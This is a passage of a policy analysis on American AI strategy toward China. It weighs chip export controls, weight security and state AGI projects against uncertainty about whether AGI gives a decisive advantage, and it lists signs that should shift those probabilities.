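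Belief in a race can do harm even if China never joins it. Companies already cite the race to argue against safety rules, and Abiri warns that when each country rushes for advantage, all of them become more vulnerable.

The choice of policy also depends on how provocative each option is. Beijing would see a public Manhattan Project for AGI as a sign that Washington expected to gain a decisive advantage. Guarding model weights or repairing weak computer networks would alarm Beijing much less, and both would help if a race began.

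### Policies that survive a wrong guess

| Policy | If AGI brings a decisive advantage | If AI spreads like electricity | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More electricity and faster permits | Powers bigger training runs | Powers factories and everyday use of AI | Slowly, but it would seldom need to |
| Better defences against cyber and biological attack | Limits what a rival can do | Limits what criminals can do | Yes |
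| Guarding model weights | Protects the lead | Modest cost, some protection from theft | Yes, but it can't recover stolen weights |
| Denying China chips | Large gain if copying is hard | Lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry | It can lift the ban but not close the new factories |
| Selling China chips | May give away the lead | Income and perhaps influence | Not for chips already in China |
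| A state-led AGI project | May win, with more risk of war and accidents | Mostly wasted money | Partly |
| Releasing the weights of the best models | Gives away the lead | Cheap and wide adoption | No |

The first three policies do reasonably well either way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) builds a whole strategy from measures like the second policy. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new weapons, so that it could get through the arrival of AGI in reasonable shape whatever happened. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. According to another RAND analysis, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still come out ahead later if the winner suffers more from the disruption AI causes.

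Some people with very different forecasts already agree on part of the list. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) brings together people who described a very fast takeoff in *AI 2027* and the main advocates of treating AI as a normal technology. They support openness by developers, independent audits, more government capacity to track AI progress, and a ban on unmonitored self-improvement. They also want the economy to benefit from AI's spread.

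Safe choices may not be enough if AGI arrives suddenly. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that American leaders had seen many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine but still had to improvise a response. They want even people who doubt an AI crisis is coming to plan for one. CNAS suggests preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI in case China gets it first. These preparations require few resources now and would matter greatly if that happened.

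Chip policy is harder because neither selling chips to China nor banning the sales is fully reversible. Chips that have been sold keep working for years. A ban can be lifted in a day, but any Chinese chip factory built in response will stay open.

When a government expects to learn more soon, it can gain by keeping the larger mistake reversible. Take the case in which p is 20 per cent and lasting denial would cost 50, so that denial loses 20 on average. Suppose instead that two years of denial cost only 10, and that by then the government will know whether AGI is decisive. If it denies chips for two years and then decides, it gains 12 on average:

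(0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 10) = 12

The government probably won't get such a clear answer in two years, and if it gets none, it will have lost 10 and face the same choice again. Still, the example shows how someone can oppose permanent controls but support controls until 2028. BIS's records also suggest that few of the H200s it has licensed have reached China. If so, Washington has more room to change course than the number of licences implies.

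Flexibility makes policy harder to predict. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes American policy reversals for leaving partners in the chip supply chain unable to plan even a short time ahead. A government could reduce this problem by announcing in advance which evidence would make it tighten or loosen the rules.

### Signs that should change the probabilities

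| Sign | Direction |
|---|---|
| Each new model speeds up AI research by more than the last one did | Towards superintelligence |
| Research speeds up once and then continues at the new pace | Towards bounded AI |
| Models become almost as good at open-ended research as at problems with checkable answers | Towards superintelligence |
| Chinese models fall more than a year behind on private tests | Towards hard copying |
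| A Chinese company matches a new American model within two months, or steals its weights | Towards easy copying |
| Huawei's output of computing power rises far above 4 per cent of Nvidia's | Towards easy copying, and chip controls become less useful |
| Beijing reserves a huge cluster for one laboratory, or sets a deadline for AGI | Towards a racing China |
| China's supply of chips grows but the share used for frontier training doesn't | Towards a China that isn't racing |
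| Realistic military tests show that AI can find hidden submarines or stop nearly all missiles | Towards a decisive advantage |
| Defenders with slightly older models keep out attackers with the newest ones | Away from a decisive advantage |
| Firms that reorganise around AI pull far ahead of those that merely buy it | Towards the comparison with electricity |

A sign should move the probability according to how much more likely the sign is if AGI will be decisive than if it won't. Suppose p is 20 per cent, so the odds are one to four. A sign that is three times as likely if AGI will be decisive raises the odds to three to four, which is a probability of 43 per cent. With B at 100 and C at 50, that is enough to change the decision from selling chips to denying them. Officials have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, reports from METR and Anthropic that AI is speeding up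 Anthropic's research are largely about the same events, so the second should move the probability much less than the first.

Some events would change the situation as well as provide evidence about it. More than 60 per cent of respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey said a government takeover of a leading laboratory, or a serious AI accident, would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, and more than 65 per cent said the release of a major open model would spread it.

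The most important signs may be the hardest to see in time. An American laboratory could keep its best model secret, and Sullivan and Feldman warn that China could race in secret too. In RAND's exercises, reported by Predd and colleagues, participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a new AGI gave its owner a lasting lead. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, such as chips, and the performance of the best models. But if takeoff lasted six months, even a good tracking system might leave only weeks to act, so Sullivan and Feldman want a plan for each of the eight worlds ready beforehand.
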